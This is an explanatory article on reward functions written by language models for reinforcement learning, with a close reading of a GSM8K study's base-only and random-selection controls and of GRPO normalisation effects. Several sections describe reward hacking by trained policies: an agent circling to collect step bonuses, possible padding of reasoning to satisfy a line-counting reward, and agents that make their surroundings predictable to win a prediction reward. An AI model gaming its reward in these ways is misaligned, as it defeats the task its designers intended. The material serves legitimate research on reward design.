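# Testing reward functions discovered by language models: base-only and random-selection controls

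## Background: rewards written by language models and added to fixed ones

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and the code that computes it is the reward function. The program being trained is called the policy when it is viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, such as a robot's movements or a language model's written answers. For decades people wrote reward functions by hand, largely by trial and error and with mixed success. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 89% of researchers and practitioners called the rewards they had designed sub-optimal.

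Language models can now write reward functions as short programs, dozens at a time. The best of these can be added to a few fixed, hand-written rewards. If the policy then does better on a test, the new rewards may be the cause, but so may several less interesting factors, and two comparison runs help to separate these explanations. A base-only control repeats the training with only the fixed rewards. A random-selection control adds the same number of generated rewards, chosen at random from all those generated. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, ran both controls on grade-school mathematics problems.

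### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 3. Whether training should encourage that answer depends on what the policy's other answers earn, since on an easy question they might all earn 3. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually gets on that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy itself, according to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and gives output i the advantage

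$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable in future and a negative one makes them less probable, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. To limit each update, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

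In a hypothetical group of four answers, one is right and earns 1, and the other three are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three answers are right and one is wrong, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays at 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A right answer's advantage is therefore three times as large when it is the only right one as when three are right. If all four are right, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no training signal, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect output.

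These figures use the standard deviation as defined in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which divides the sum of squared differences by the group size. The paper's formula also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by three instead of four would give 1.5 and −0.5 in the first group, with the same signs and proportions. When several reward terms score one output, Ahmadi and colleagues add them up before this step, so only the total enters the formula.

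### The reward-search loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is a benchmark that places 14 published methods in a common framework. It divides the search for rewards into stages that most of these methods share. First, a language model receives a description of the task, often with the source code of the environment (the simulator or problem set in which the policy acts), and writes a batch of candidate reward functions, usually in Python.

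Automatic checks then remove broken code. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, check the code's syntax, load its dependencies, and run it to see whether the outputs have the right shape. Some systems also try to judge quality at this point. CARD, for example, stores earlier attempts at the task and tests whether a candidate reward function ranks the successful ones above the failures.

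The system trains at least one policy with each surviving candidate, which is the slowest step. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) estimate that a single evaluation takes hours for robotics and similar control tasks, and a full search takes hundreds of hours. Many searches save time with screening runs, which are short training runs that score one candidate each. The system then measures how well each trained policy does the task, ranks the candidates and puts the results into the prompt for the next batch. Along with the final score, Ma and colleagues include the value of each reward component over the course of training, to show the language model which components the policy managed to improve. They ran five rounds of 16 candidates and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 candidates per environment.

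*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes in detail one round from a rerun of the Eureka method, in which the task was to press a button with a simulated robot arm. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all eight passed the code checks, and each trained a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Passing the checks is evidently a poor guide to whether a function works as a reward, and much of the method's performance comes from picking the best of the eight after seeing the results.

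The pool is all the rewards a search produces, good and bad. The selected set is the rewards the designer keeps, usually the top few by rank.

### The reward design problem

The loop is an attempt to solve a problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated before language models could write code. They separate two things that are easy to run together: the reward, which drives learning, and a fitness function, which judges the result from outside. The best reward is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness across the environments of interest. In the notation of later work, slightly simplified,

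$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} \; F(\mathrm{train}(R))$$

where train(R) is the policy that a fixed training algorithm produces under the reward R, and F is the separate measure, such as a success rate or a test score.

Singh and colleagues used a small experiment to show why F itself may not be the best reward. A simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not add to fitness, but the animal cannot eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst, which the fitness function ignores. Performance had a fairly narrow peak at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards kept the animal free of thirst far more often but did badly,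 because they made drinking so attractive that it neglected to eat. Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the same idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, where they treat the problem as choosing an agent's internal goals to serve its designer's goals.

So a generated reward that never checks whether an answer is correct may still help a policy learn to give correct answers. Whether it does has to be tested using F.

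The equation does not show that training is random. Two runs under the same reward with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's randomness) give different policies with different scores. Jaswal and colleagues therefore define the target as the expected value of F and estimate it from three seeds per candidate. If a search trains each candidate only once, it ranks them on the score from a single run, and the top candidate is likely to be lucky as well as good. The problem is worse when candidates differ greatly. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average generated reward fails and that finding a good one takes several runs of the search.

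### From Eureka to the methods of 2026

Most of this work comes from robotics. In 2023, Language to Rewards had a language model set the parameters of reward templates that people had written, while Text2Reward had it write the reward code and revise it after human feedback. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Text2Reward matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of a seventeen-task suite. Eureka, also from 2023, automated the revision loop and outperformed expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. It refined only the best candidate from each round. Its successors changed which past results the search keeps and how it uses them. REvolve keeps a population of candidates, RF-Agent keeps a search tree, and the 2026 system of Li and colleagues lets a language-model agent consult the full record of past runs and decide what to try next. Others changed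 what the search covers. Cardenoso and Caarls had the system devise its own measure of success, Jaswal and colleagues searched over the policy's observations as well as its rewards, and *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks with simpler rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues applied the loop outside robotics, to a language model's mathematical reasoning. It is less clear that the added complexity helps, since most of the design choices that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested showed no clear benefit.

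### Replacing the environment's reward or adding to it

Eureka hides any reward code that comes with the environment and replaces it entirely with the generated function. The original measure is used only as F, to score the finished policy.

Other systems keep the environment's reward in the training signal to some degree. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pass the environment's reward to the generated function as an input and train on the function's output. The first function they print starts from that reward and adds bonuses to it, but the interface does not require this. *MAESTRO* (2025) uses a weighted average of the generated reward and the environment's reward, and falls back on the environment's reward alone after three failed generations in a row.

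Ahmadi and colleagues go furthest in keeping the original reward. They protect the base rewards by including them at full value in every run, adding the generated terms on top, and using code checks to reject any candidate that redefines a base reward.

Designers add generated rewards to a fixed base for several reasons. The base usually contains the only direct check on the goal, such as whether the final answer is right, and a generated function that scores layout or length needs to be paired with that check. A fixed base also makes runs comparable, because they differ only in what was added, and it makes a base-only control possible. Finally, nothing guarantees what behavior free-form reward code will lead to.

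One restricted kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model assign each state s a progress score Φ(s), and for a move from s to the next state s′ they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's reward. Here γ is the discount, a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run the added amounts cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no behaviour can change, so the guarantee holds however wrong the scores are. In a three-state test problem, the same policy was best under four different sets of scores, one of which had values 10 to 20 times the size of the base reward. Reward functions like those from Eureka and Text2Reward do not have this form, so adding one to an unchanged base reward can change which behaviour earns the most.

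Protecting the code of the base reward does not protect its influence. Wang and colleagues describe a case of what they call reward flooding. In a grid puzzle where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting the bonus, and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point for language models that every added component is one more thing a policy can exploit. Ahmadi and colleagues cite the damage that harsh penalty terms can do early in training as a practical reason to keep the base on at all times, though added terms can still outweigh it.

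### Five possible parts of a gain

When a policy trained with base and discovered rewards beats an earlier one, extra training and selection among candidate rewards can account for very different shares of the gain, as Wang and colleagues' results show. On the key-and-door puzzle, success rose from 2.3% with the environment's reward alone to 97.6% with a generated reward that the language model had revised after short trial runs. Extra training on the environment's reward alone explained almost none of this gain, leaving success 92.9 points below the full method. Taking the best of three unrevised functions came within 5.3 points of the full method, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero with ten seeds.

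The result was reversed on a simulated one-legged hopper, where the default reward did much better than the revised one when both had the same training budget. The revised reward reached a mean return (total reward per episode) of 472, slightly above the default's 453, but the revision had used up to 600 extra episodes of trial runs. With the same total of 1,600 episodes, the default reward reached 882.

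A gain from added rewards can have five parts, and each calls for its own control:

1. More training. The improved policy may have had more steps than the one beside it, or the comparison may be with a model that had no reinforcement learning at all. The base-only control, run for the same number of steps, addresses this.
2. More terms. Extra terms alter the size and spread of the total reward whatever they measure. The control is a set of content-free terms, or placebos, which have the scale and spread of real rewards but carry no information about the quality of an output.
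3. The content of the terms, which is what most people mean when they credit a discovered reward. Once placebos have accounted for the mere presence of terms, runs that leave out one real term at a time help to locate the rest of the effect.
4. Selection among candidates. The search may owe its success to picking a few good functions from a mostly poor pool. The random-k control addresses this, with k equal to the size of the selected set. Selection can also inflate the winner's measured score, and for that the remedy is a final test on questions that played no part in the search.
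5. Chance, in the training run, in the test questions and in the random draw itself. Repeated seeds, a large enough test and several independent draws are the controls here.

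## The GSM8K study that ran both controls

In May 2026, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad reported a search for reward functions that kept the rest of the training fixed. The task was GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Its test set has 1,319 questions.

### Set-up

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about three billion parameters. It could already solve most problems of this kind. NVIDIA's *Model Information*, which reproduces Meta's test results, lists its GSM8K score as 77.7% when the prompt includes eight worked examples. Ahmadi and colleagues trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They stored the weights at four bits each to save memory.

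The model had to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. Three base rewards, which the authors describe as checks on correctness, scored the output in every run. Kimi K2, a much larger language model, wrote the candidate rewards to add to them. In each of five rounds, it received sample problems and a ranked summary of how earlier candidates had done, then wrote ten new functions. The system automatically checked which modules each function imported, scanned its code structure for forbidden operations, limited the computing resources it could use, and tried it on a small batch of outputs.

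The authors then screened each candidate by adding it to the three base rewards and training for 500 GRPO steps, always starting from the same Llama model. They chose 500 because Unsloth's *Tutorial*, a beginner's guide to GRPO from the makers of their training software, advises at least 300. These runs are short, covering at most 2,000 questions with four answers to a group and an effective batch of four. The whole search took about 40 hours on a single graphics card, or about 48 minutes per candidate, and produced a pool of 50 rewards.

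The authors assembled seven combinations of three to ten rewards from this pool, added each one to the base rewards with equal weights, and trained the original Llama model again. Six of the combinations were trained for 500 steps and one, an early pilot, for 300. The base-only control used the same settings and seed with nothing added. For the random-selection control, they drew five rewards uniformly at random from the pool of 50. They used the GSM8K test set both to rank the candidates and to report the final results, so the winners' scores are probably somewhat too high.

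### Accuracy and F1

The authors rank rewards by F1, a measure that usually balances two kinds of error. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In a medical test, precision is the share of positive results that are right, and recall is the share of sick people that the test finds. For mathematics problems, the authors count a readable, correct answer as a true positive (TP), a readable, wrong answer as a false positive (FP), and an output with no readable answer between the solution tags as a false negative (FN).

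Every question falls into exactly one of these groups, so the three counts add up to the number of questions, N. Accuracy, a, is TP/N. It follows that

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\,TP}{N + TP} = \frac{2a}{1 + a}$$

F1 is therefore accuracy on a different scale. The study doesn't include this derivation, but its published figures match it to three decimal places. An accuracy of 0.438 gives 0.876/1.438 = 0.609, and an accuracy of 0.660 gives 1.320/1.660 = 0.795. These are the F1 scores that Ahmadi and colleagues list for base-only training and for their best combination. A wrong answer and an unreadable one lower F1 by the same amount, so it can't balance correct answers against compliance with the format, which is the reason they give for choosing it.

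The paper therefore reports some findings twice. For example, it reports that the top six rewards have F1 above 0.75 and that about 12% of rewards exceed 0.60 accuracy. These are the same finding, because six is 12% of the 50 rewards and an F1 of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.60.

Taken separately, precision and recall show whether a policy failed by getting the sum wrong or by misplacing the answer. Ahmadi's (2026) master's thesis on the same search, *Search-Based Reward Function Optimization for LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, reports an accuracy of 0.6603 and a precision of 0.7181 for the best combination. The only whole-number counts that fit are 871 correct answers, 342 wrong ones and 106 that the parser could not read. Ahmadi takes the precision as a sign that the discovered rewards improved the model's reasoning, but supporting that claim would require the precision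 from base-only training for comparison.

### What the search found

Most of the 50 rewards made little difference. Most F1 scores fell between 0.55 and 0.65, around the 0.609 that the base rewards reached alone. Mean F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round, below the base-only score, to 0.632 in the fifth, with a dip to 0.604 in the third. The authors read the rise as evidence that ranked feedback helps Kimi K2 write better rewards. This evidence is weak because each round has only ten candidates and a few scores are extremely low. A single candidate scoring 0.059 instead of a typical 0.60 lowers its round's mean by 0.054, which is more than the whole rise of 0.036.

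The top of the ranking is more striking. These were the five best rewards when the authors added each one alone to the base:

| Reward | Round | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| `thinking_steps_count` | 5 | 0.787 |
| `thinking_has_calc` | 5 | 0.786 |
| `numeric_reasoning_depth` | 4 | 0.783 |
| `step_by_step_accuracy` | 2 | 0.779 |
| `reasoning_completeness` | 2 | 0.754 |

The best-scoring reward function counts the non-empty lines in the reasoning and gives 3 points for three or more, 2 for two and 1 for one. It subtracts a point if the reasoning is missing, and it ignores the answer. The second-best looks for arithmetic in the reasoning but doesn't check whether it is right. The fourth-best checks the answer and also looks for arithmetic steps, giving a combined score from −1 to 4.

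Among the top ten, the four rewards that score only the reasoning have a mean F1 of 0.759, the four that score both reasoning and answer have 0.757, and the two that score only the answer have 0.695. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that another check on the answer adds little because the base rewards already check it, whereas a score for the reasoning gives the policy something new to learn from. That is plausible, but two rewards are a very small sample, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive. Across the pool, the number of lines in a reward's code was almost uncorrelated with F1 (correlation 0.04).

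### Three rewards that wrecked training

Three rewards did far worse than the base-only control. Their accuracies, converted from F1 with the formula above, were about 3% for `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, 6% for `thinking_no_answer_leak` and 9% for `thinking_length_range`.

The paper gives one explanation for all three. Each has a harsh penalty and no correctness gate, so the penalty applies whether or not the answer is right. Early in training, before the policy has found outputs that earn high rewards, avoiding the penalty is the easiest way to raise the score, so the updates push the policy in that direction.

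The names suggest how this worked in each case. A penalty for leaking the answer into the reasoning would penalize ordinary correct working, since the last line of a calculation is usually the answer. A penalty for reasoning outside a set length would penalize solutions that need more steps than the limit allows. A reward that trades efficiency against accuracy could favor a quick guess over a worked solution. Llama could already solve most such problems under a different prompt, so if high-reward outputs were hard to find at first, the required tags may have been a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

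The five rewards in the random-selection control included `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, one of the three failures, and accuracy fell to 2.4% even though the base rewards were still on. More than a quarter of such draws would contain at least one of the three, and the control used only one draw.

The published accuracy and recall also imply 32 correct answers, 1,277 wrong ones and 10 that the parser could not read. The policy had learned to put an answer in the right place almost every time, but nearly all of its answers were wrong.

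### Results

The table gives the main results. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, and the paper gives no recall for the first two rows.

| Rewards added to the base | F1 | Accuracy (95% interval) | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base-only control) | 0.609 | 0.438 (0.412–0.466) | not available |
| Best single reward | 0.787 | 0.649 (0.624–0.674) | not available |
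| Top three | 0.738 | 0.585 (0.558–0.611) | 19% |
| Top five | 0.789 | 0.651 (0.626–0.677) | 7% |
| Best five (one from each round) | 0.795 | 0.660 (0.635–0.686) | 8% |
| Five correctness-oriented rewards | 0.784 | 0.644 (0.619–0.670) | 9% |
| Top seven | 0.782 | 0.641 (0.616–0.667) | 6% |
| Top ten | 0.787 | 0.648 (0.622–0.673) | 6% |
| Five, 300-step pilot | 0.743 | 0.591 (0.564–0.617) | 7% |
| Random five (random-k control) | 0.047 | 0.024 (0.017–0.033) | 1% |

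Training with the best five added rewards beat base-only training by 22 percentage points of accuracy. Adding only the line counter gave a gain of 21 points.

Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that several rewards together give a stronger training signal than the best single one, but their repeat runs make this doubtful. They trained with the best five rewards together under two more seeds and got F1 scores of 0.795, 0.789 and 0.771 across the three runs. The mean is 0.785, slightly below the line counter's 0.787. They ran every other configuration, including the line counter and the two controls, only once.

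The authors compared the seven combinations in pairs using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one policy gets right and the other gets wrong. Because some of the 21 comparisons will look significant by luck, they lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. By that standard, the five combinations with at least five rewards and 500 steps are indistinguishable. The other two, the top three and the 300-step pilot, are significantly worse than those five, with p-values below one in a million. The test accounts for chance only in the questions, not in the training runs.

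The pilot's low score also suggests that training length matters a good deal at this scale. The authors acknowledge that 500 steps may be too few to show what some rewards can do, and they propose training with the best ones for 2,000 steps.

The study also compares the trained model with five untrained models of two to four billion parameters, the best of which, Qwen3 4B, scored 63.4%. The comparison omits Llama itself, whose published score of 77.7% is higher than any result in the table, including the best five's 66.0%. The test conditions differed, since Meta supplied worked examples, while the study used compressed weights and required its own answer tags. But the training may have helped the model use its existing abilities in an unfamiliar format more than it taught new mathematics.

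### Strict and flexible answer parsing

All the scores so far depend on strict parsing, which counts an answer only if it appears between the correct tags. The study also rescored its combinations with a flexible parser, which searches the whole output for a number when the strict parser finds nothing.

This added only 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points for the large combinations. The best five rose from 0.660 to 0.673, while the top three rose from 0.585 to 0.677, marginally ahead of the best five. The strict parser had found no answer in about 245 of the top three's outputs, though roughly half of those contained the right answer.

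This changes the meaning of the highly significant difference between three rewards and five, because the policy trained with three was about as good at the mathematics but worse at putting its answers where the parser could extract them. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still list "base only < three-reward < five large ensembles" among their main findings, even though the difference between three and five disappears with flexible parsing.

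The authors give no flexible score for base-only training, so what happens to the first half is unknown. They give no recall for it either, so readers cannot work out how many of its failures were unreadable. If many were, part of the 22-point gain is better formatting. A flexible score for this policy would show how large that part is, and it would need no new training if the authors kept the policy's outputs.

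### The audit for padded reasoning

A policy rewarded for writing more lines might pad its answers by breaking its reasoning into more lines without reasoning any better. The authors checked for this in the trained policy's answers to the test questions, which averaged 6.13 lines of reasoning, about twice the three needed for full marks. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines and incorrect ones 5.51. Arithmetic was also denser in the correct answers, at 0.63 against 0.51 on the authors' measure. The authors argue that if the policy were padding with empty lines, incorrect answers would have about as many lines as correct ones, or more. They conclude that the evidence does not support the simplest form of padding.

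Padding a response with empty lines could not have raised the reward, because the printed code of `thinking_steps_count` discards empty lines before it counts. The function does reward any text on separate lines, such as a sentence broken into three lines or the same line written three times. Looking for empty lines would not reveal either trick. The paper describes the function as counting distinct lines, but the code has no check for repeats.

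Comparing correct with incorrect answers from one policy also can't show what the reward changed. Harder problems may need more lines, and answers that go wrong may stop early, with or without a line-counting reward. A more useful comparison would be with the base-only policy on the same questions. If the policy with the added reward wrote twice as many lines and the extra lines contained no new steps, that would be padding, even if its correct answers were longer than its incorrect ones. The density figures are some evidence that the lines in correct answers contain real calculation. The line counter worked so well on its own, but it's unclear whether it made the policy reason more or only lay out its reasoning differently.

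### The authors' conclusion

Base-only training reached an F1 of 0.609. Training with five rewards chosen by rank reached almost 0.80, while training with five chosen at random reached only 0.047. Ahmadi and colleagues mainly conclude from the two controls that the gain comes from feeding ranked results back into the search, and that simply adding more rewards would not have produced it. They see the discovered rewards as complementing the base rewards, not as separate targets for the policy to exploit.

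The researchers present the work as a test of method, in which the order of the configurations matters more than the absolute scores, and they don't claim a record on GSM8K. They limit the finding to one policy, one reward-writing model and one benchmark. The reward functions would need rewriting for a task with other tags or non-numeric answers. The researchers released their code, the generated rewards and a record of which questions were answered correctly, so others can recompute the significance tests and repeat the controls with new seeds and new random draws.

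## How an added term changes training while the base rewards stay intact

Ahmadi and colleagues protect the base rewards in their GSM8K study, so added terms don't change how many points those rewards contribute for each answer. Added terms can still change how strongly the base rewards affect the policy, because they change the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which GRPO uses to compute the advantages it trains on.

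### A worked group of four answers

The study gives no worked example, but its published point values are enough to build one. The two format rewards give 3 and 2 points to an output with all its tags in place. The third base reward gives 3 points for the right number and subtracts 1.5 for a wrong one. A well-formatted right answer has a base total of 8, and a well-formatted wrong answer has 3.5.

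Suppose the added reward is the study's line counter, which gives 1 point for one line of reasoning and 3 points for three or more. The group has one right answer, which is short, and three wrong ones, two of which are long.

| Answer | Base total | Line counter | Advantage, base only | Advantage, one counter added | Advantage, five such terms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one line | 8 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.49 | −0.39 |
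| Wrong, three lines | 3.5 | 3 | −0.58 | −0.08 | +0.93 |
| Wrong, three lines | 3.5 | 3 | −0.58 | −0.08 | +0.93 |
| Wrong, one line | 3.5 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.33 | −1.46 |

With one counter, the right answer still has the highest advantage. But training now barely discourages the two long wrong answers, and it discourages the short wrong answer more than twice as strongly as before, although all three are equally wrong. The right answer's advantage first becomes negative with four terms that score the answers the same way. With five, GRPO would make the right answer less probable and the long wrong answers more probable, even though the base rewards still give the right answer 4.5 points more than any other.

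The base total of 8 is misleading, because 5 of those points are for format. Every answer in this group earned them, so they disappear when GRPO subtracts the mean. The gap between right and wrong answers can also be smaller than 4.5. In the study, a wrong number within 10% of the right one earns 0.9 points instead of −1.5, for a base total of 5.9. With one line counter added, a near miss in three lines gets 8.9, and a right answer in one line gets 9.

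### Dilution of the base reward

The worked group is a bad case, because the right answer happens to be short and all five added terms agree. A more neutral case assumes k added terms that are independent of the base total and of each other, each with variance v within a group. Let B be the base total, with standard deviation σ_B, and let T be the sum of everything. Variances of independent quantities add up, so T has variance σ_B² + kv. The covariance of B and T is just σ_B², since nothing else in the total varies with B. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

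$$\mathrm{corr}(B, T) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + kv}} = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + kv}}$$

In the worked group, σ_B² is 3.80 and the line counter has a variance of 1. Adding one independent term with that variance lowers the correlation between the base reward and the total reward from 1 to 0.89. Five terms lower it to 0.66 and ten to 0.52. The typical gap in advantage between right and wrong answers shrinks by about the same factor, from 2.31 with no added terms to roughly 1.5 with five. In some groups the gap shrinks more than this. If each of the five terms gave 1 or 3 points at random, the right answer would end up with a negative advantage in about 5% of such groups.

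Terms that measure the same thing dilute the base faster, because the sum of k identical terms has variance k²v. Five identical terms would lower the correlation to 0.36. Rewards that a language model writes for one task may well overlap. For example, three of the five best rewards in the GSM8K search were a line counter, a check for arithmetic and a measure of "numeric reasoning depth".

Yet the study's combination of ten rewards reached 64.8% accuracy, about the same as its top five. One reason may be that six of the ten score the answer as well as, or instead of, the reasoning. Such terms tend to rise and fall with the base reward, so they reinforce it. Dilution can also fade during training. The policy trained with the line counter averaged about six lines of reasoning, and once nearly every answer has at least three lines, the counter gives them all 3 points and stops affecting the advantages.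 Terms cause lasting trouble when they are unrelated to correctness and keep varying between answers. Recording the correlation between the base and total rewards within each group during a training run measures this directly, without extra training.

### Groups in which the base rewards cancel

Multiplying the added reward by a small coefficient seems an obvious safeguard. In the worked group it helps, since a line counter with a coefficient of 0.01 would hardly move the advantages. But now suppose all four answers are wrong and well formatted. Every base total is 3.5, and subtracting the mean removes the base completely. With x_i for the line counter's score and λ for its coefficient, the advantage is

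$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (x_i - \bar{x})}{\lambda \sigma_x} = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

The coefficient λ cancels during normalization, so scores of 1, 3, 3 and 1 give advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1 whether λ is 1 or 0.01. Software adds a small constant to the denominator, but a constant of 0.0001 reduces these advantages by only 1% when λ is 0.01.

The same thing happens when all four answers are right. Tied groups provide no signal under base-only training, so the policy learns from them only through the added term. A policy that answers 44% of questions correctly, like the base-only policy in the GSM8K study, would get all four answers right or all four wrong on at least 14% of prompts, and on more if some questions are much harder than others. The study's base rewards would break some of these ties, because near misses and missing tags also change the total.

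When the base rewards tie, the result depends entirely on what the added term favours, so giving a small term full weight is not always harmful. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on 30 competition problems without reference answers. They gave each response +1 for agreeing with the majority of its group and −1 otherwise, then adjusted the majority's rewards by at most 0.05 according to statistics of the model's own token predictions. They note that the coefficient approximately cancels in unanimous groups, yet both versions of the adjustment raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about two percentage points.

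### Wang's collapse experiments

Yu Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that cancellation can ruin training. Wang trained language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents, which act over many steps instead of giving one answer. The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the agent earns 10 points for finishing within 50 steps and nothing for failing.

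At each step the agent also predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an episode, all but the first and last scores cancel, so the added rewards total at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

All eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate reached 34% at training step 25 and fell to zero by step 85, while its prediction accuracy rose to 100% because it had learned to make its surroundings predictable. In Wang's replays, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why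 a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

Wang explains the collapse as a feedback loop. Early in training, the agent often fails every attempt in a group, so all the attempts get the same task reward and differ only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so these small differences affect the policy as much as differences in task reward would, and they push it towards predictable behaviour. The agent then succeeds less often, so more groups contain only failures. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of such groups rose to 100% and stayed there.

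These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, averaged over the last six evaluations during training:

| Training reward and normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, usual GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added, coefficient 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Coefficient 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Coefficient 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Coefficient 0.1, lowered slowly to zero | 0.0% |
| Coefficient 0.1, lowered to zero during the early gains | 40.1% |
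| Coefficient 0.1, groups with no success dropped | 39.6% |
| Coefficient 0.1, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |

Cutting the coefficient by a factor of ten did not shrink the largest advantages, as expected from the algebra. They were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 at coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In a group of four single responses, the maximum is 1.73. Wang's software could produce much larger values because it computed the mean and standard deviation over every step of the four episodes, up to 200 values. The amplification in the GSM8K study would have been milder, but the coefficient cancels in the same way whenever the base totals tie.

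Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still didn't help, since a run with the same normalisation and no prediction reward reached 52.6%. The division had to be removed early. When Wang removed it from a run that had already collapsed, eleven further evaluations all gave zero. Results from other training methods are also consistent with the division causing the collapse. A variant of GRPO that also divides by a within-group standard deviation collapsed, while three methods without that division, including PPO, did not.

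The collapse also occurred on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% in the easier version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in the harder one. WebShop gives partial scores, so the collapse can occur without exact ties in the task reward, as long as that reward varies less than the added one. The policy must also be able to raise the added reward through its behaviour, since random noise with the same variance lowered success without driving it to zero.

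Wang registered the predictions, including some that turned out wrong, before the runs finished. But most variants had a single seed, all used one model family, and all the collapses involved one kind of prediction reward. The same process may have contributed to the three GSM8K rewards that wrecked training, but nobody has checked how often the base totals tied in those runs.

### Why potential-based shaping does not help here

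Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ gives each state a score. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged, provided that the scores do not depend on the policy. Hounwanou and colleagues use the method with a language model's progress scores. Wang's prediction reward looked safe partly because it resembles this method, but its scores rated the policy's own predictions, so the theorem did not apply.

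A designer who scores whole responses, as in the GSM8K study, has a more basic problem. Treat the prompt q as the starting state and the complete response as a single move that ends the episode. The guarantee needs the final state to have a fixed score, normally zero, so the added reward is

$$\gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(q) = -\Phi(q)$$

The added total is the same for every response to the prompt, so GRPO subtracts it along with the group mean, and training proceeds as if nothing had been added. Splitting the response into tokens doesn't change the total, because with γ = 1 the scores of the intermediate states cancel. If the designer instead gave different final scores to different responses, the line counter would fit the formula, but so would any other function of the response, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

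So an added term that distinguishes between responses to the same prompt can change which policy is best, but it doesn't always. If the policy can write three lines and also get the answer right, doing both earns the most under any number of line counters. But suppose that on some question, writing more makes the policy less accurate. With one counter, three lines earn 2 points more than one line, and a right answer earns 4.5 points more than a wrong one. A policy that maximised this reward would write three lines even if that lowered its accuracy by up to 44 percentage points. With three counters, the extra lines would earn 6 points, so it would write them even if that made every answer wrong.

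### Removing the division or dropping groups

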